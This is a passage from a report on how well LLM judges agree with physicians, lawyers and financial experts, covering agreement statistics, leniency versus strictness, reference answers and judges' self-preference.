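
| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | Run the new judge on the answers that experts have already graded |
| New or updated system | Have experts grade a random sample of its answers |
| New law, standard or clinical guideline | Have experts review the stored grades it affects |

Developers can test a new judge on the stored answers without more expert grading, because the experts' grades stay valid. But each time a developer revises the judge's prompt to do better on those answers, they become less useful as a test, so some should stay unused until the final check. Updating the system being judged takes more work, even if the judge stays the same, because the new version may make different mistakes or present them more persuasively.

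## What comparisons with experts have found in medicine, law and finance

Most of the published comparisons between LLM judges and specialists come from medicine, and their results vary widely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026. For 13 of them, they list the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. They did the same for two other measures:

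| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Agreement rate | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

At most 36 of the 134 studies contribute to this table, and fewer if some reported more than one measure.

Agreement with experts varies partly because the tasks differ. A panel of four models reached 96% agreement on multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, where one option is right. GPT-5.2 reached only 66% when it classified links between terms and medical concepts as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Agreement tends to be among the lowest for open-ended counselling. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of counselling responses had a correlation of only 0.48 with the experts' ratings.

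Measured agreement also depends on whether a judge has to match any one expert or the majority. Li and colleagues cite a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time. The first measure is more lenient because when two doctors disagree about whether an answer passes, any verdict will match one of them. Small changes to the material can also greatly reduce agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, and 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

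The review can't show how much a reference answer helps, because its studies differ in many other ways. Only six of the 134 studies gave the judge retrieved evidence such as a guideline or patient record, though some others supplied a reference directly. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Some comparisons also remove errors that a developer needs to know about. In *MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark, a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. Twenty clinicians scored answers on three criteria. The researchers averaged the three scores, then rescaled the averages so that every rater had the same mean and spread. A panel that scored every answer a point too high would get the same agreement after this step, so the result doesn't measure leniency. The method also slightly favours the panel, because it compares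 the panel's average with the clinicians' average, which varies less than one clinician's score.

### Questions from doctors at work

Exam questions are tidier than the ones doctors ask during a shift, so *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 lightly reworded questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 US physicians chose between two answers to a question in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which answer. They chose separately for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

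The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. They had no reference answer, received the text without citations, and gave all five verdicts in one reply with minimal reasoning.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order:

> tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

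Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs in total. Assuming no ties, the published averages correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of judges | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |

A random ranking would order 15 of the 30 pairs correctly on average. Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system. But GPT-5.5 and the panel can't have picked the same best system as the physicians on every criterion, because each had a negative tau on at least one. A judge that puts the right system first has already ordered three of the six pairs correctly, so its tau on that criterion can't be negative.

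These correlations are rough, because swapping two neighbouring systems on one criterion changes a judge's average by 0.07. Some swaps would hardly count as mistakes. On accuracy, for example, Claude and Gemini almost tied, with physicians' wins minus losses at −1.5% and −2.1%. GPT-5.5's own position is clearer, because the physicians ranked it last on all five criteria.

The physicians are also an imperfect standard. They agreed little with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. They spent about two minutes or less on half of the comparisons, and nobody independently established which answers were correct. Their accuracy ratings also increased with answer length. The table shows each system's wins minus losses on accuracy, as a percentage of comparisons, when its answer was the longer or shorter of the two.

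| System | Its answer was longer | Its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

Longer answers may have been more accurate, for instance because they mentioned an exception, or the physicians may have taken detail as a sign of accuracy, as LLM judges sometimes do. The study can't show which explanation is right. A developer who tuned a judge to match these physicians could therefore train it to favor longer answers without noticing. Judges and physicians agreed most on completeness, where both tended to rate longer answers higher.

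OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers is affiliated with the company. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. This casts more doubt on OpenEvidence's first place than on the comparison with the LLM judges, which were given the same answers. Feng and colleagues mention another evaluation that ranked general-purpose tools above OpenEvidence. In that evaluation, 12 physicians from one institution scored answers one at a time against a rubric. Results from experts also depend on the questions and the method.

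### Answers that should have asked for more information

A pairwise ranking can't show how many bad answers a judge would pass. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested this for one kind of bad answer, a confident reply that ignores missing information. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good response should notice the gap and, for example, ask for the patient's weight before suggesting a dose.

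Four models answered, and four judges decided whether each response had handled the gap properly. The judges had the shortened conversation and a definition of good behaviour, but no reference answer. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the 200 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. One approved 26 and the other 35.

| Judge | Approved | Approved despite the stricter clinician's rejection | Approved despite the other clinician's rejection |
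|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 of 24 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 of 24 | 8 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 of 24 | 5 of 15 |

All four judges approved significantly more responses than the stricter clinician. By that clinician's standard, GPT-5.5 had a false acceptance rate of 71% and a false rejection rate of 4%. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

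A model can have nearly the same approval rate as a clinician and still disagree about which responses to approve. Gemini approved 72% of the responses, and the more lenient clinician approved 70%. But Gemini approved eight of the 15 responses that this clinician rejected, and rejected seven of the 35 that this clinician approved.

Requiring all four judges to agree helped only partly, since the stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 responses they unanimously approved. The kappa between the clinicians was 0.47, so they often disagreed about how much caution was enough.

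The automatic deletions were also crude. Of the 33 conversations behind the 50 responses, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 were still answerable and seven concerned rewriting or administrative tasks. These flaws don't seem to have caused the leniency, because the gap between judges and humans grew from 21 to 29 percentage points on the 28 responses where Afrasyab thought clinically relevant information really was missing. That calculation uses a majority vote that includes his own grades, a weakness he acknowledges.

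The test measures whether a response is suitably cautious, so a judge could do badly on it and still catch a wrong drug dose. But these responses were bad partly because they sounded confident, and the judges often did not penalize that.

### A German benchmark with ten physicians

Judges did better on questions with a short, settled answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used 3,800 flashcards that German medical students revise from, each with one gap to fill. Five models answered every card, and physicians marked the 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians graded the same 200 cards, and nine LLM judges graded the full set.

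The table shows each judge's agreement with the physicians' majority verdict on those 200 cards. For comparison, the first row shows each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% |
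| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash came close to the average physician, although it is one of Google's cheaper models. The best panel of five judges had a kappa of 0.695, almost the same as Gemini alone, even though the researchers picked that panel because it did best on these cards.

The physicians could see the flashcard's own answer as guidance. The description of the LLM judges' prompt covers their role, the marking criteria and the five answers, but leaves unclear whether they also saw the flashcard's answer. If they did, the result mainly shows that they can compare an answer with a reference. Either way, filling a gap on a flashcard probably leaves less room for persuasive prose than explaining a treatment plan.

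The judges also rarely abstained from grading. The typical physician abstained on 13.7% of grades for the hardest cards and 2.7% for the easiest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained. Because the agreement figures leave out abstentions, they don't show how good the judges' grades were on answers that a physician felt unqualified to grade, which are also the answers a developer would most want to send to a specialist.

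### When judges grade their own answers

All three studies found signs of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers written by the same model or a related one. Feng and colleagues found it was strongest for GPT-5.5, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility. A general preference for long answers can't explain this, because GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons.

It is easy to overestimate self-preference, since a lenient judge is generous to every model, including its own. Afrasyab separated the two. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own responses, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them, a gap of 16 percentage points. But GPT-5.5 also approved other models' responses more often than those judges did, by about five points. Subtracting this general leniency leaves 11 points:

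> Self-preference = extra approval for its own answers − extra approval for other models' answers = 16 − 5 = 11 points

With only 50 responses per model, the figure for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance, but the effect for all four judges combined was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

An effect of this size can change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own responses as overconfident, which put it second among the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident, close to the worst rate. Averaging all four judges gave a more stable ranking, and removing any one judge did not change the order.

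Philipp and colleagues compared the grades that five LLM judges gave their own answers with the grades that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four judges marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the outside judges did, and one small Qwen model did so 4 points less often. Judges also favoured related models in five of six comparisons. This method holds answer quality constant but doesn't adjust for how lenient each judge is in general, so the true self-preference could be smaller.

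A model may favour its own answers because it accepts the same wrong facts when grading that it used when answering. This is a simpler explanation than the model recognising its own writing. Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment supports it, since judges agreed with experts much less on questions the judges themselves had answered wrongly. None of the medical studies separates this effect from a preference for a familiar style. If wrong beliefs are the cause, hiding which model wrote an answer won't help, and a judge from another company will help only if it knows the correct fact.

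### Agreement on one criterion but not another

An LLM judge that agrees well with experts on one criterion may disagree with them on others. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written second opinions on difficult cases, describes a study in which Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a panel helped little. The paper also cites a study by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI graders.

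Bokov and colleagues tried to bring the scores of their own judge, GPT-OSS-120B, closer to those of six physicians by using a program to search for better instructions for each criterion. The table shows the average difference between the judge's score and a physician's, on a scale from 0 to 3, for five of the criteria on cases not used in the search.

| Criterion | Best starting prompt | After the search |
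|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The search halved the error on factual grounding, which covers whether the opinion sticks to the facts of the case. It didn't help with safety. The judge did worst on the final conclusion, with an average error of 1.67 points. Giving every answer 1.5 would have done better, because no score on this scale is more than 1.5 points away from the middle. (The measure includes a penalty, which may have raised the figure.)

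The final conclusion was also the only criterion for which the judge could see the correct diagnosis, so giving a judge a reference doesn't guarantee good scores. The problem may be the criterion's definition, which combines clarity, agreement with the diagnosis, support from the evidence and suitable uncertainty in one score. A physician and a judge could easily weight these differently.

### A strict judge of cardiology answers

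Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, found a judge that made the opposite kind of mistake. They trained models on textbooks and papers about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, and had DeepSeek R1 grade answers to 417 questions. The judge could read the passage from which each question came. To check it, an expert graded 20 of the answers:

| DeepSeek R1's verdict | Expert: correct | Expert: partly correct | Expert: incorrect |
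|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (13 answers) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect (7 answers) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The expert confirmed every answer the judge had passed, but thought three of the seven it had failed were fully correct. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that the method suits automated grading when the judge has enough context.

The judge passed no wrong answers in the 20-answer sample, but this is weak evidence of its reliability because only four answers were not fully correct. If its true false acceptance rate were 50%, it would still catch all four about 6% of the time. All 20 answers also came from one small model, so the check doesn't show how the judge would treat answers from a more fluent model.

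The judge's strictness could still distort a comparison between models, because a model trained on the same texts will tend to use their wording, while a general-purpose model may give a correct answer in other words. Ahrens and colleagues raise a related concern, that the judge may score some answers higher because of their style. In their main test, however, the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 3.7 came first.

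### Law, finance and counselling

There is less evidence from law. In the statute study described in the first section, the LLM judge was too strict 12 times as often as it was too lenient, mostly on underspecified answers. Practising lawyers might agree with some of the judge's strict ratings, since they may consider an unspecified condition a serious fault.

On the Thai bar exam, how lenient the LLM judges seem depends on which examiner they are compared with. For the essay that left out the decisive section of the law, the judges' average mark was 5.7. That is far more lenient than the examiner who gave 1, but slightly stricter than the two who gave 7 and 8. The judges' average is close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a mark near either figure. Reporting only the two averages would suggest good agreement and hide the disagreement among the examiners.

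In finance, the best evidence is still Krumdick and colleagues' comparison with professionals, in which a human-written reference greatly improved GPT-4o's agreement with them on questions it couldn't answer itself. Vishnubhotla and colleagues included requests for financial advice, but the agreement figures reported above measure how consistent a judge's verdicts were, not whether they matched a financial adviser's, so a judge could score as very consistent while approving the same unsuitable pension advice in all the study's languages.

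Eighteen of the 134 studies in the larger healthcare review cover mental and behavioural health. Li, Akhtar and colleagues list one dietetics study among the 49 in their review, and it also covered mental health. In the larger review, an LLM judge of counselling responses agreed with experts 73% of the time, ten percentage points below the median for all tasks. Counselling responses have no single correct version, and experts judge them partly on empathy and tone, so fluency is harder to separate from quality than in answers about a drug dose or a lease limit.

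### Are judges lenient without a reference and strict with one?

In the clearest medical results, judges without a reference passed too many overconfident responses, and a judge with the source passage failed correct answers about electrocardiography. This may mean that judges are lenient when they have nothing to check against and strict when they do. The results in this table, taken from elsewhere in the report, are a better test of that idea. The second and fourth rows are approximate because they are calculated from the balanced accuracies in Kumar and colleagues' study.

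| Answers and judge | What the judge could check against | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete medical conversations, GPT-5.5 | Nothing | 71% | 4% |
| Claims about documents, three judges | Nothing | about 42% | 43% |
| Solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11% | 31% |
| Claims about documents, three judges | Source document | about 28% | 15% |
| Electrocardiography, DeepSeek R1 | Source passage | 0 of 4 | 3 of 16 |
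| Solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The first row, which uses the stricter clinician's grades, is the only one of the three results without a reference that shows clear leniency. In the other two, Claude was much more likely to fail a correct solar-cell answer than to pass a wrong one, and the judges of claims made both mistakes about equally often. When they had something to check against, the judges of claims were lenient, because they missed unsupported claims more often than they wrongly rejected supported ones.

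There are other exceptions. In *BLUEX v2*, which uses Brazilian entrance exams, the judge had marking points, but when it erred it was still usually too lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had the verified answer, but with a minimal prompt their errors were still mostly lenient. *MEDIC* (2024), a framework for testing clinical models, compared three judges with one clinician on 73 open-ended questions and found that their strictness varied by criterion. All three were stricter than the clinician on whether the advice was practical, but on patient safety two showed no clear difference and the third was slightly more generous.

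In the rows that repeat the same questions, giving the judge something to check against reduced both kinds of mistake, for the solar-cell questions and for the claims. This finding is more reliable than the rule. Kranti and Vajjala's experiment in three languages supports the first half of the rule, because judges there gave wrong answers too much credit until they had a reference. But a reference seems mainly to make a judge more accurate, and the remaining mistakes can be in either direction.

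Some of the apparent pattern comes from the mix of answers. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, so it leans neither way:

| Sample of 100 answers | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct, 20 wrong | 2 | 8 |
| 20 correct, 80 wrong | 8 | 2 |

The same judge looks strict in the first sample and lenient in the second. Real studies have this problem too. Only about a fifth of the solar-cell answers were correct. Out of every 100 answers, Claude, with nothing to check against, passed about nine wrong ones and failed about six correct ones. By that count it was lenient, although its false rejection rate was nearly three times its false acceptance rate. In the electrocardiography sample, 16 of 20 answers were correct, so a judge could wrongly fail up to 16 answers but wrongly pass at most four.

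The mix of good and bad answers can't fully explain the one-sided errors. The responses GPT-5.5 graded were almost evenly split between good and bad by the stricter clinician's standard, yet 17 of its 18 mistakes were in the same direction. A likely reason is that an overconfident response may contain no false statement for the judge to check against its existing knowledge. The judge must instead detect what the user left out, and fluent text doesn't show that anything is missing.

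When a judge has a reference answer, its strictness often has a different cause. The reference contains details as well as the main point, and the judge may treat every detail as necessary. The statute judge failed underspecified answers, and the judge in Xie and colleagues' example failed an answer for omitting a release date. In *MedRealMM*, the LLM judges scored answers lower than the physicians did, mainly on required content. In all three cases, the judge required more content than people did, which would favour longer answers even if style had no effect on the score.

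The wording of the prompt also affects how LLM judges mark. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges made the two kinds of mistake about equally often when given detailed instructions. Li and colleagues describe a model acting as an examiner in medical education that marked leniently until the researchers told it to be stricter.

A developer should therefore measure leniency before correcting for it. Raising the pass mark might help with a judge like GPT-5.5 on incomplete conversations. On solar-cell questions without a reference, it would make Claude reject more correct answers, and Claude already rejects 31% of them.
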